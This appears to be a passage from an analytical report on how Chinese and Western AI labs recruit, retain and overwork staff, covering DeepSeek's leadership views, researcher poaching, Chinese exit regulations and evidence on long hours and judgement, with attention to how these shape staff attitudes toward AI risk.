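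Liang's plan for reaching AGI includes recursive self-improvement. He described progress to the investors as a staircase. Models first learned to reason step by step, and then to act as agents. The next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job, much as a new employee spends two months getting to know a company. After that, he expects a model to be able to do research and develop its own successor. He puts robots last, because by then models will build them instead of people.

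He likes this order because it saves effort. Each stage helps with the next, so his staff can keep working without much overtime. He said starting with robots would be exhausting. Later in the transcript he appears to say the same about "general intelligence", which Momentum Works translates literally. But the wording nearly matches his remarks about robots in his opening talk, so the transcript probably has the wrong term.

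Liang said that many people at DeepSeek think each new model is meant first to help them build the next one and second to serve users. He added that the models were already very useful for this but still worked alongside people rather than on their own. Liang described this kind of automated research to his investors as a way to make the work easier, while the people who signed the July letter wanted tools to slow it down.

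The complete Chinese text contains no remark about AI being dangerous. Liang uses the word for risk, 风险, several times, but always about business or staff leaving. He treats false answers from chatbots as a low-priority product problem. He says that an AI capable of continual learning could replace people everywhere, but doesn't say what would happen to them. ChinaTalk also noticed that the dangers of AGI never come up.

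He talks a great deal about restraint, by which he means restraint about profit, though an English reader might take it for caution. He argues that a company hoping to capture 5 percent of the world's economic output will lose to one that would settle for 1 percent. He showed no such restraint about scale, and said it would be wonderful to spend all the new money on chips within six months.

His view of how AGI will arrive may partly explain his calm. He told the investors that the so-called singularity, when AI starts improving itself, would be a long, continuous process. Someone who expects this could reasonably think there will be time to notice and fix problems. But he also said that progress could become non-linear once AI speeds up AI research, which would leave less time.

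Liang's silence about danger at one meeting doesn't show that he never thinks about it. The recording has gaps, and the investors asked about chips, profits and product plans, never about safety. A founder raising billions also has little to gain by bringing up disaster unprompted. Still, the silence is weak evidence that danger doesn't preoccupy him, because he spent much of the four hours on his ultimate goals and would probably have mentioned it then if it did.

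At least one of his researchers has raised the subject in public. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* reports on a November 2025 panel at which a DeepSeek researcher predicted that AI would begin replacing some jobs within five to ten years, and said that technology companies should act as whistle-blowers and warn society. The researcher also said that in ten to twenty years AI might destabilise the social order, and companies would have to become guardians of human safety. These concerns are mostly about unemployment and upheaval, and only loosely about losing control of AI, but they are far gloomier than anything Liang told his investors.

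Liang wants assigned work to take up no more than half of anyone's time at DeepSeek, and researchers choose what to do with the rest. Someone worried about AI could spend that time studying its dangers without asking permission, as long as the work needed few chips. Delaying a release would be much harder, because by Liang's account such a decision would need broad agreement, and most of the people who would have to agree joined to build AGI.

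### Departures, investors and departments

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's one essential interest was keeping its team together. He was sure it would reach AGI sooner or later if nobody left. He said that turnover had always been lower than at rival companies. This could make a common view of risk more likely to form at DeepSeek than at xAI, because DeepSeek's researchers have had time to influence each other, but only if they discuss the subject.

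Rivals had begun to hire some of DeepSeek's best-known authors. Besides Wang, who went to Tencent, LabIndex lists Wei Haoran, the main author of DeepSeek's work on reading text from images, who left around Chinese New Year 2026. Ruan Chong, who had been there since the High-Flyer days, left in early 2025 and later joined a self-driving company. Guo went to ByteDance. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a LatePost report that Guo's pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options.

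Only four people left a team of more than 100, and LabIndex says there was no mass exit. They seem more likely to have left over money than over any dispute about safety. DeepSeek had never raised outside funds, so nobody knew what its employees' options were worth, and some employees had started to wonder as competitors went public. Someone close to the company told LatePost that those who stayed "still have some idealism".

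Liang relied on money as well as idealism. In 2024 he said that money was never the problem and that he had no plans to raise any soon. But in June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, at a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money, according to Sinocism (2026). Liang himself put in 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan raised. Tencent, which had recently hired one of his core authors, put in 10 billion. A state AI fund put in 1 billion, although Liang had told the investors that the government wouldn't give him a cent.

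He said that the round had largely removed the risk of losing people, because employees now had valuable options. This was sensible, but it fits awkwardly with his claim that a shared vision holds the company together. He partly answered this by saying that if the most important and longest-serving employees stay, others will too, even with fewer options, because they want to be somewhere that can achieve AGI.

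DeepSeek's hiring had also started to change. By spring 2026 it was advertising for people to work on agent products who knew existing tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. This is consistent with Liang's 2023 argument that experience helps with short-term goals, since building a product to match a rival's is one. He told the investors that DeepSeek would have to divide into departments, some with a fairly strict hierarchy and others still loose and flat, because many things could no longer progress without them. The company was also becoming attractive to people who mainly wanted valuable shares, the problem Anthropic faced when its stock rose.

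## How other Chinese labs and labs elsewhere choose staff

Not all Chinese labs share DeepSeek's preference for beginners. ByteDance hires at every level and keeps extra researchers in case rivals hire some away. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, has put a former OpenAI researcher in charge of its models. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and still draws heavily on its students.

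Yao Shunyu, the researcher Tencent hired from OpenAI, doubts that nationality explains much about how labs work. At AGI-Next, a meeting of Chinese lab leaders in Beijing on 10 January 2026, he said that American labs may differ more from one another than from Chinese labs, and that the same was true within China. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* gives an abridged translation of the meeting.

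### Choosing graduates

ByteDance builds its models in a department called Seed, and has published unusually full details of how Seed picks graduates. Its elite scheme for people finishing doctorates, Top Seed, started in May 2024. According to 心月, in *字节启动2026届Top Seed校招 计划招募约30位大模型顶尖人才*, the scheme was meant for the top 5 percent of people in the field and in April 2025 set out to hire about 30. Liao (2025) reported in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Boosts Campus Hiring by 25%* that ByteDance as a whole planned to hire more than 5,000 graduates in that year's campaign. Top Seed therefore made up less than 1 percent of the planned intake.

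Applicants to Top Seed need deep expertise in one area of AI, strong papers or open-source work to prove it, and "firm technical conviction", according to ByteDance's *Top Seed Talent Program*. An insider told 心月 that enthusiasm counts for more than past results, but on its own page ByteDance calls past achievements necessary and gives potential equal weight. ByteDance (2024) said that future mentors conduct the technical interviews for the related internships. Interns who do well can get a permanent job, but they have to pass another interview to enter Top Seed.

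The pay is very high for a first job. A doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance in 2026 described a package of 6 million yuan a year, or nearly $900,000, in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. It included cash, a bonus, ByteDance options and "Doubao shares", a special stock for AI staff named after the company's chatbot. According to the same article, top graduates at ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent get 5 million yuan or more, and each company has a few dozen of them. An ordinary researcher gets 2 to 3 million. Doctoral interns in important areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with an average of about 10,000 a month two years earlier.

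In April 2026 Seed opened its main campus recruitment to people with bachelor's and master's degrees as well (ByteDance, 2026). It planned to hire about 100 people worldwide. 心月 (2026) reported in *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* that Seed cared most about whether candidates really aimed for the upper limit of intelligence and had the patience for long-term work.

This is mission screening for a mission much like DeepSeek's. Someone who doubts that anybody should push AI to its limits would struggle to answer sincerely, and might not apply. But most people who want to build the most capable AI possible have probably thought about what it could do, and some of them must find that frightening. The screen seems more likely to remove people who want AI development to stop than people who think it is dangerous.

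ByteDance also recruits some people interested in safety through a separate scheme. Its Top Seed page advises candidates who want to work on "AI safety, privacy and security" to apply to Soaring Star, and gives the same advice to those interested in search, recommendations and advertising. If Seed's staff and the company's safety specialists rarely work together, the people training the models could have fewer colleagues who worry about AI risk. The separation isn't complete, though. Two of the mentors on the 2024 internship page listed "super alignment", research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, among their interests. ByteDance's *Research Scientist Graduate (Seed-LLM)* (2026), a job advert, includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in the team's work. And "AI safety" in Soaring Star may mean protecting ordinary products from abuse.

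Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, is a professor at Tsinghua, which gives the company a recruiting advantage that ByteDance can't easily buy. 华尔街见闻 reports that many students who want him to supervise their master's degree or doctorate join Zhipu first to improve their chances. Much of the selection has already happened through the university's entrance exam. A student who depends on Tang for both a degree and a job has good reason to be careful about disagreeing with him, even if he welcomes disagreement.

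Other companies have copied the academic approach. When two Shanghai start-ups wanted the same doctoral student in 2026, the one with university backing won by offering a teaching post. Some AI companies instead press graduates to start quickly, offering a signing bonus of three months' pay for starting within a week, two months' pay for starting within two weeks and nothing after three weeks. A graduate who wanted the full bonus would have little time to ask former employees how the company treats safety.

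Many of the youngest researchers prefer start-ups such as Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, because they think helping to train a leading model now will do more for their careers than extra pay would. This reasoning appeals to ambitious people and doesn't depend on any view of AI's dangers.

### Hiring from rivals

Experienced researchers are scarcer than graduates. In an article by the business outlet 36Kr, carried by 华尔街见闻, a headhunter said that only about 200 people in China could lead the pretraining of a large model. Researchers call their knowledge a "recipe". A single full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, so a lab can save money by paying several million to someone who knows which experiments to skip.

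| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou Chang | Alibaba | ByteDance Seed | Second half of 2024 |
| Wu Yonghui | Google | ByteDance Seed | Early 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI | Tencent | Appointed chief AI scientist in December 2025 |
| Guo Daya | DeepSeek | ByteDance Seed | Reported in April 2026 |
| Cheng Ye'an | Zhipu | Moonshot | 2026 |
| Tian Yonglong | OpenAI | Tencent | July 2026 |
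| Feng Jiashi | ByteDance Seed | Tencent | By November 2026 |
| Lin Junyang | Alibaba's Qwen team | His own start-up | 2026 |

徐 (2026), in *AI人才3次大迁徙*, quotes a headhunter who counts three waves of hiring, in which companies poached staff first from Baidu, then from a group of six AI start-ups, and then from Alibaba and DeepSeek. ByteDance has since become a target too. It lost nearly 70 important technical staff from Seed in 2025, according to 华尔街见闻. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives the same figure for the year to November 2026, probably repeating the older count, and adds that about 30 of them went to Tencent.

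ByteDance and Tencent have both brought in leaders from American labs, but have used them differently. ByteDance hired Wu, who had spent 17 years at Google and worked on Gemini. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* reported that he would answer directly to ByteDance's chief executive and not to Zhu Wenjia, who ran Seed. Zhu was an experienced engineer in search, recommendations and advertising, but had never trained a large model himself. Wu later took over Seed.

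Tencent took a bigger risk on a young researcher. Yao was born in 1998 and joined OpenAI only in 2024, after studying at Tsinghua and Princeton (Yu, *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*, 2026). On 17 December 2025, Tencent named him chief AI scientist, reporting to its president (Caixin, *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI*, 2026). His colleague Tian followed and by September was in charge of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Tian reports to Yao (TechNode, 2026).

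Headhunters now use these appointments to recruit others. They tell researchers that they may be one of several hundred stars at OpenAI but could run the whole AI effort at a big Chinese company. This pitch addresses the doubt some OpenAI staff had about how much influence they would have at Meta. It probably appeals most to people who want to be in charge, including those who think AI is dangerous and want a say in how a lab handles it, though nothing Yao or Tian has said in public suggests that this was their reason.

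The reported pay needs the same caution as Meta's. LatePost's figure for Guo depended on the value of his options. On 16 April Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, denied online rumours that Guo had a salary of nearly 100 million yuan a year. Yicai (2026) quotes him as saying that all Seed recruits get cash plus ByteDance and Doubao options that vest over four years, with no special conditions. Both accounts could be true, because a standard package can still be worth a very large sum if it includes enough options. The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI* notes that Tencent also dismissed a figure of 100 million yuan for Yao as a rumour but gave no other figure.

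Alibaba's Qwen team relied on a leader who had come up through the company. Lin Junyang was already working on large models there in 2021, when colleagues who designed chips asked him what models would look like in three years. He replied that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. He was still there when he told this story at AGI-Next, but he left later in 2026 to found Pragmatik Labs, an agent company in Shanghai. Yu Bowen, who led Qwen's post-training, left at the same time. DIGITIMES had reported in March that another core Qwen researcher was joining Seed.

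A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says Moonshot and DeepSeek have kept their people for longer. He says core staff rarely left DeepSeek until one recently left to start a company. He overlooks Guo, so he may also be too positive about Moonshot. The start-ups can at least afford to compete now, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have raised large sums, and Zhipu and the Shanghai start-up MiniMax have gone public.

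An employee of one large company told 36Kr that the company had listed a rival's ten most important people and planned to approach each of them. It would first offer the person a job. If that failed, it would encourage them to start a company and help them find investors, because either departure would weaken the rival. Since these people are chosen for their value to the rival, their leaving changes the mix of opinions only if the most valuable researchers think differently from the rest.

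This movement should make the labs' staff more alike. Suppose two labs of equal size differ by 30 percentage points in the share of staff concerned about catastrophic risk. If a tenth of each lab's staff moves to the other every year, and those who move are typical of the lab they leave, the gap shrinks by a fifth each year, to about 15 points after three years. These numbers are invented, and 30 people are probably much less than a tenth of Seed. But the share who move is much higher among the few hundred people who matter most, so senior researchers at ByteDance and Tencent may be more alike than you would expect from their employers' reputations.

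### Two teams for one job

ByteDance protects itself against poaching by hiring more people than it needs. An anonymous employee told 36Kr that Seed always keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas. If a competitor hires away one whole team, the other can fill the gap, and even the departure of someone in a central job will have little effect. A headhunter who works for several of the companies saw the same pattern, with Tencent hiring in bursts when it builds a team and ByteDance recruiting steadily whether or not it has vacancies.

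Competition between teams can speed up research, because each has to worry about the other. It also weakens researchers' influence over safety decisions. Staff who are hard to replace have some influence because they can slow a project down by refusing to work on it. If a second team at ByteDance can take over the same week, a refusal barely delays the work. A researcher at Moonshot or DeepSeek who knows something that few colleagues know would be harder to ignore.

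Tencent, by contrast, has tried to reduce duplication. On 23 July 2026 it merged its language-model and multimodal departments and put Yao in charge of both, according to 钛媒体's *AI人事变阵*. Bo Liefeng, who had run the multimodal department, later began the process of leaving, and Pang Tianyu, a chief research scientist, resigned in November after less than nine months. ChinaTechNews connects the exits with the reorganisation but doesn't give either man's reasons. Some overlap may remain, since Feng reportedly heads a multimodal team at Tencent's AGI Research Center while Tian heads multimodal models for its Hunyuan team.

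Lin said that meeting customers' needs already used most of the Qwen team's computing power, whereas American labs put a great deal of theirs into research on next-generation models. A researcher at Alibaba who wanted to try something speculative, including a safety project, therefore had to compete with customers for computing power.

### What lab leaders mean by risk

The speakers at AGI-Next talked a good deal about risk, but they mostly meant the risk that a research project fails.

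Yao said that China had many talented people but perhaps not enough who would make very risky bets or try to open up a new approach. He said people preferred "safer problems" such as pretraining, which is difficult but which everyone knows can be done. Long-term memory and continual learning were risky, in his view, because nobody knew how to do them or whether they were possible. He attributed part of the difference to time, since OpenAI had started in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023. He also thought that Chinese labs cared too much about rankings, and praised DeepSeek for caring less.

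Lin agreed that Americans were more willing to take risks, and pointed to rich people who had backed early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents. He saw a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and called that estimate very optimistic. He also thought younger Chinese researchers were becoming bolder. Tang thought some of them, including Lin and Yao, already dared to do very risky things, and hoped the government could help free their time for real innovation.

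If Chinese labs act on this advice, they will hire people who can tolerate failure. Some of these people might also be relaxed about catastrophe, because someone comfortable with long odds in one part of life may be comfortable with them in others. But a researcher could easily be bold about experiments and very cautious about catastrophe. A failed experiment on continual learning wastes some chips and a few months, and the loss falls on the lab that chose to run it, while a catastrophe would fall on people who had no say in the gamble.

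A preference for low-risk research problems could even be bad for AI safety. Nobody knows how to keep control of an AI system much more capable than people, or whether anyone can, so in Yao's terms controlling one is about as risky a research topic as exists. A lab whose staff prefer problems with known solutions would tend to avoid it. Bolder recruits might be more willing to work on it, if their managers gave them the chips.

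Speakers at AGI-Next did mention danger. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, quoted a conversation with his company's chatbot to the effect that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. So he had considered the fear and decided not to act on it. Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua computer scientist who gave the closing remarks, spoke of widespread anxiety that AI might surpass people and become a new kind of subject in its own right. ChinaTalk cut the panel discussion to half its length, so the speakers may have said more about danger than the English text contains.

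### The state's hand in hiring and travel

The Chinese government affects who works where, but published rules and anonymous reports support different claims about how.

The clearest published rule is a regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026, announced in Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4, according to the bilingual text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other national authorities stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The authorities must normally explain the decision in writing and tell the person how to challenge it, but they can stay silent if an explanation might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

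Lawyers disagree about how far the regulation reaches. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, argue that the authorities can't stop someone merely because of their job or employer, and that the regulation creates no completely new system of exit approval. They still advise companies to review the case of any employee who plans to join a competitor abroad. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, reads it more broadly in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), as a clear basis for exit bans on security grounds even when nobody has broken an export rule. The wording of Article 4 supports Song and Guan's reading. But they also point out that an older law already lets the authorities stop anyone whose departure may endanger national security, so a researcher who has done nothing wrong has less protection than Article 4 alone suggests. CISTEC cites reports that in March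 2026, months before the new regulation existed, China barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI agent company that Meta was buying, from leaving the country.

The claim that leading AI researchers need permission to travel rests on unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that government agencies had begun requiring people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission if the agencies considered their work strategically important. In September Bloomberg reported that some of these people's spouses and children now needed approval too. *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, relayed Bloomberg's caution that this was not a blanket ban and might not apply to every family. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) covers the same Bloomberg story, so it doesn't independently confirm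 it. If the reports are right, the permission requirement has some basis other than the new regulation, which came out two months after the first report.

Travel limits could act as a hiring filter even if nobody at a lab intends it, because they make a senior job in China less attractive to people with family abroad or plans to return there. In January Lin told his audience he had just come back from the San Francisco Bay Area, but a successor at Alibaba might now need permission for such a trip. The limits haven't deterred everyone. Tian joined Tencent two months after Bloomberg's first report, and *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) described a growing number of AI researchers moving back to China.

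China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them, but this doesn't by itself give a Party branch at a private lab the right to choose researchers. The state may also influence hiring as a customer or investor. Zhipu concentrates on state customers, according to ChinaTalk, and a state fund supplied 2 percent of DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A large customer can affect what a lab builds, and therefore whom it needs, more easily than a very small shareholder can.

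### Labs outside China and the United States

Some labs are hard to label by country. ByteDance lists San Jose, Seattle and Singapore among Seed's locations, so a graduate can join a Chinese lab without living in China. Anyone surveying "Chinese" and "Western" labs to compare them would have to decide how to classify staff at those sites.

American companies' foreign offices have also supplied founders for labs elsewhere. In 2023 Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind to start Mistral in Paris with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta's research lab in the city. The same year Llion Jones and David Ha, both formerly of Google, founded Sakana AI in Tokyo with Ren Ito, a former diplomat. Both companies could offer ambitious AI research to people who didn't want to move to California, so location was probably an early hiring filter. As with Meta's stars, the founders would have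 brought the range of opinions at their old employers. Early thinking about AI risk at a European or Japanese lab founded this way may come more from Google and Meta than from the country it is in.

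## Long working hours as a filter and as a limit on deliberation

DeepSeek discourages overtime, while people at several of its rivals report working 70 hours a week or more. Long hours could affect views of AI risk at a lab in two ways. They change who applies and who stays, for example by putting off people with young children. They may also change how those who stay think, argue and object. Either effect could occur without the other, since one lab might attract people who can work long hours and still argue well, while another might employ an ordinary mix of people and leave them too tired to argue.

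### 996 and the law

The best-known long-hours schedule is China's 996, which runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, for a total of 72 hours. That total includes meals, so someone who takes two hours of breaks a day works 60 hours. According to ChinaTalk, the schedule emerged in the mid-2000s and became normal as Chinese internet companies competed to add users and features. Hours were even longer at some employers, including the e-commerce company Pinduoduo, where staff reportedly worked up to 380 hours a month, or about 88 a week. In 2019 developers protested on the code-sharing site GitHub through a project called 996.ICU, named after a joke that people who work 996 end up in intensive care (Chappell, 2021).

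The 996 schedule was already illegal in China before 2021, although people often say it was outlawed that year, including Royle (2026) in *Despite China's 996 culture*. China Briefing's *"996" is Ruled Illegal* gives the legal limits as eight hours a day and 40 a week, with at most 36 hours of overtime a month. Even with two hours of breaks a day, someone working 996 reaches the monthly overtime limit in less than two weeks.

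On 26 August 2021, China's Supreme People's Court and labour ministry published ten example cases about overtime. In one, a parcel-delivery company had dismissed a worker for refusing to work 996, and an arbitration committee ordered it to pay him 8,000 yuan (about $1,240). In another, a man who regularly worked more than 300 hours a month had died near the end of a 12-hour night shift, and his two employers had to pay his family about 767,000 yuan.

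Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021) explains that typical cases are edited summaries that don't bind lower courts, though judges have to look them up and usually find them persuasive. So the authorities confirmed that 996 was illegal without creating a new ban. And 8,000 yuan is unlikely to deter a technology company. Employers can also apply to use a flexible-hours system, with no overtime pay, for staff whose hours are hard to measure.

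Some companies did cut their hours that summer. ByteDance's video app Douyin stopped alternating five-day and six-day weeks, and some ByteDance employees were unhappy that their pay then fell by 10 to 20 percent because they earned less overtime. The change doesn't seem to have lasted in AI. iTiger's *AI Division Staff Begin Post-Holiday Breaks After Intensive Spring Festival Campaigns* describes AI staff at ByteDance and Tencent working through the Spring Festival holiday in February 2026. Tencent's staff did so partly because people were waiting for DeepSeek to release V4, which didn't come out until late April.

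### Boasts, adverts and takeaway meals

In 2025, Western investors and founders began recommending similar hours. Royle quotes Harry Stebbings, who runs the investment fund 20VC, telling European founders that seven days a week was "the required velocity to win right now". Fortune reports that Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, found it "mind-boggling" that anyone could expect to build something extraordinary in 38 hours a week. Neither remark is evidence of how long anybody works, and both men profit if other people work more.

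Job adverts are more informative, because they tell applicants what the employer wants. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, collected several examples in August 2025. Lovable, a Swedish start-up whose AI builds software, asked for "long hours, high pace" and added that "candidates must thrive under high urgency, with AGI timelines approaching". The start-up Sonatic advertised a job that required people on site seven days a week, according to prorevnews' *AI sparks 100 hour workweek* (2025), which reproduces an Axios item. Royle also mentions reports that some companies were considering 996 clauses in employment contracts, but does not name the companies.

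The same Axios item contains the only measurement among these reports. Ramp, a corporate card provider, recorded a jump in weekend takeaway food transactions in San Francisco in 2025. This suggests that more people were working on Saturdays, but the data covers many kinds of company. The figure would also rise if a business doubled its staff or started paying for weekend lunches.

People are bad at counting their own hours, too. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson et al., 2011) compared Americans' estimates of their working week with their time diaries. People who claimed very long weeks overestimated the most, and those who claimed 75 hours or more were too high by about 25 hours. If AI researchers make similar mistakes, a reported 80-hour week could be 55 or 60 hours. Filev (2025), who founded an AI company, thinks many claims of 100-hour weeks are exaggerated or describe a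 pace nobody can keep up.

### What staff at the labs report

Most figures for the labs come from three pieces of journalism. LabIndex, which seems to summarise an investigation by LatePost, reports that engineers at Google, OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance work 70 to 80 hours a week. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks* (JL, 2025) reproduces a longer extract, which names Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Apple and OpenAI.

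The third is a set of BBC interviews from August 2026. TechSpot reports that workers described pushes of more than 90 hours a week at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that one former OpenAI employee had worked 70 or more in most weeks. Allwork.Space's *AI Promised A Four-Day Workweek. Tech Workers Say They’re Working 90-Hour Weeks* (2026) covers the same interviews, so it doesn't add independent support. OpenAI had encouraged other companies that year to experiment with a four-day week, but the former employee said OpenAI hadn't tried one while they worked there.

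| Lab | Engineers, according to LabIndex | Top researchers and executives, according to Olson and Bobrowsky | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 70–80 | No figure | An engineer wrote of "grinding in the office day and night" (The Pragmatic Engineer) |
| OpenAI | 70–80 | 80–100 | Pushes of over 90, and 70 or more in most weeks for one person (TechSpot) |
| Google | 70–80 | 80–100 | Co-founder Sergey Brin urged AI staff to work 60 (The Pragmatic Engineer) |
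| ByteDance | 70–80 | No figure | Holiday work in February 2026 (iTiger) |
| Anthropic | No figure | 80–100 | Pushes of over 90 (TechSpot) |

We can't rank the labs by these numbers, because LabIndex gives one range for four companies and the Wall Street Journal gives one for a group of them. The Journal article also covers only the most senior people, who may work longer than their colleagues or talk more freely to reporters. Brin's message urging people to work 60 hours is hard to reconcile with the figure for Google, since it would have little point if they already worked 75. Some teams at Google probably worked that much and others didn't.

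It seems safe to conclude that weeks well above 40 hours are common at all five labs, including Anthropic. A lab's emphasis on safety is therefore a poor predictor of whether its staff work long hours.

### DeepSeek's rule against overtime

DeepSeek is the exception. According to LabIndex, most of its employees leave between 6 and 7 p.m. on weekdays. They don't clock in, and they have no explicit performance reviews or deadlines. The company pays for sports courses and gym visits after work. Someone who arrived at 10 a.m. and left at 6.30 p.m. five days a week would spend about 43 hours there, including lunch.

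Liang Wenfeng has given several reasons. LabIndex reports his view that a person can do high-quality work for at most six to eight hours a day, and that people who make decisions when tired waste precious computing time. In the leaked transcript of his talk to investors, published by Gelonghui, he adds that research needs a relaxed environment because researchers have to be interested in a problem and keep thinking about it in their own time. He also says that DeepSeek concentrates on very few things, so there is less work to share out. He accepts that many of its products are unfinished as a result.

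English versions make the rule sound a little stricter than it is. Royle quotes Liang as saying, "We generally don't work overtime," but the Chinese phrase, 不太加班, is closer to "not much overtime". She also describes the event as a session with staff, but he was talking to investors. Unlike employees, they might not have known if he was wrong about staff hours.

The argument about computing time makes most sense for a lab that is short of chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an experiment occupies a cluster for three days and an exhausted engineer is 5 percentage points more likely to set it up wrongly. The expected loss is 5 percent of 72 hours, or about three and a half hours of the cluster's time. If the cluster would otherwise stand idle overnight, staying late to start the experiment is still worth it. If other experiments are already waiting, as they usually are at a lab with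 few chips, starting at midnight gains nothing and the extra mistakes still waste cluster time. DeepSeek and a richer rival could therefore both be right about overtime.

*The Lights Never Dim* (2026) contradicts Liang. It describes engineers at DeepSeek's Beijing office at 2 a.m., lights on past midnight in Hangzhou and a rumoured expectation of 100 hours a week, but names no source for the rumour. Its most concrete detail is that a scalp-massage business near the Hangzhou office stays open until 9.30 p.m. for DeepSeek staff, supposedly at the start of their "second shift", but staff who left work at 7 p.m. could also be its customers. The article also says that OpenAI and Google keep a sustainable pace, but people who work there have told reporters the opposite.

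LatePost's account deserves more weight. Trivium China's *DeepSeek runs a radically different AI lab* (2026) confirms that LatePost published a long investigation of the company on 1 April, and LatePost's account agrees with what Liang said in private several weeks later. Both LatePost and Liang may still understate the hours worked just before a release. Some of the lights could also be on because people are pursuing their own ideas, since Liang leaves about half of their time unassigned. But it would take much better evidence to show that DeepSeek routinely expects 100 hours.

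### Whom long hours keep out

Long hours favour people with few other demands on their time. ChinaTalk says that many Chinese technology companies prefer young candidates because they don't have families and can work longer. DeepSeek's staff are young too, but the company says it hires young people for their boldness and fresh thinking, so a young workforce doesn't by itself show that a lab selects for long hours. Filev writes that he could not keep up the pace of his late teens now that he is in his 40s and has children.

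Some people also leave, while others may stay only because they can't, as with Musk's "hardcore" ultimatum at Twitter. TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks* reports that some Meta employees told the BBC they had been "drafted" into AI teams and could not refuse without quitting. In Interconnects' *Burning out*, an AI researcher writes that Apple once ran programmes to save the marriages of engineers who worked extremely long hours and travelled constantly to China, and suspects that similar harm is happening in AI.

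Long hours could greatly change the makeup of a lab's staff but barely change the staff's views of risk. Suppose 40 percent of qualified applicants care for children or other relatives, and these carers are a third as likely as other applicants to accept a 70-hour week. Carers will then make up only about 18 percent of the staff. If 60 percent of carers and 50 percent of the others are concerned about catastrophic risk, the concerned share falls from 54 percent of applicants to 52 percent of staff. For a much larger change, carers and non-carers would have to disagree sharply about AI, which is unlikely if ordinary background traits predict concern as weakly as they did in the American survey.

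Selection by belief could matter more. Lovable justifies the long hours in its advert by saying that AGI is coming soon. Someone who thinks the next three years will decide humanity's future has much more reason to give up weekends than someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology. Several of the researchers in the Wall Street Journal article compared their circumstances to war. Long hours might therefore attract people who take AGI seriously. This group includes both the most excited and the most frightened, so even the sign of r in the earlier selection formula is unclear.

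### What fatigue and hurry do to judgement

Nobody has published a study of how working hours affect judgement at an AI lab. The closest evidence comes from studies of civil servants, munitions workers, volunteers in sleep laboratories and trainee priests.

Marianna Virtanen and colleagues (2009), in *Long Working Hours and Cognitive Function*, studied 2,214 middle-aged, full-time British civil servants from the Whitehall II study, who took five cognitive tests in the late 1990s and again about five years later. People who worked more than 55 hours a week had lower vocabulary scores both times than people who worked 40 or fewer, and their reasoning scores declined more. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for education, income, health and sleep problems.

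The reasoning result is more worrying than the vocabulary result, because vocabulary changes slowly in middle age and a gap at the start may only reflect differences between people who work long hours and people who don't. But the study did not assign hours at random, and it found links on only two of the five tests. The civil servants were also much older than most AI researchers, so the study provides some evidence about the effects of decades of overwork but little about the effects on a 27-year-old in the second year of long hours.

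Sleep experiments can show cause and effect. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Hans Van Dongen and colleagues studied 48 healthy adults and randomly assigned some of them to four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. By the end, those on six hours or less did as badly on some tests of attention and memory as people who had stayed awake for one or two whole nights. Their ratings of their own sleepiness levelled off while their performance kept getting worse, so a tired researcher who feels fine may still be impaired.

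Two smaller experiments tested decisions directly. In *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making* (1999), Yvonne Harrison and James Horne had ten people play a realistic marketing game, once after normal sleep and once after about 32 hours awake. Without sleep, the players could still read and reason about written arguments, but they stuck to failing plans and struggled to take in that the situation had changed. In *Insufficient Sleep* (2017), Angelina Maric and colleagues restricted 14 young men to five hours of sleep a night for a week. The men became more willing to gamble for a larger sum instead of taking a smaller certain one, and didn't realise they had changed.

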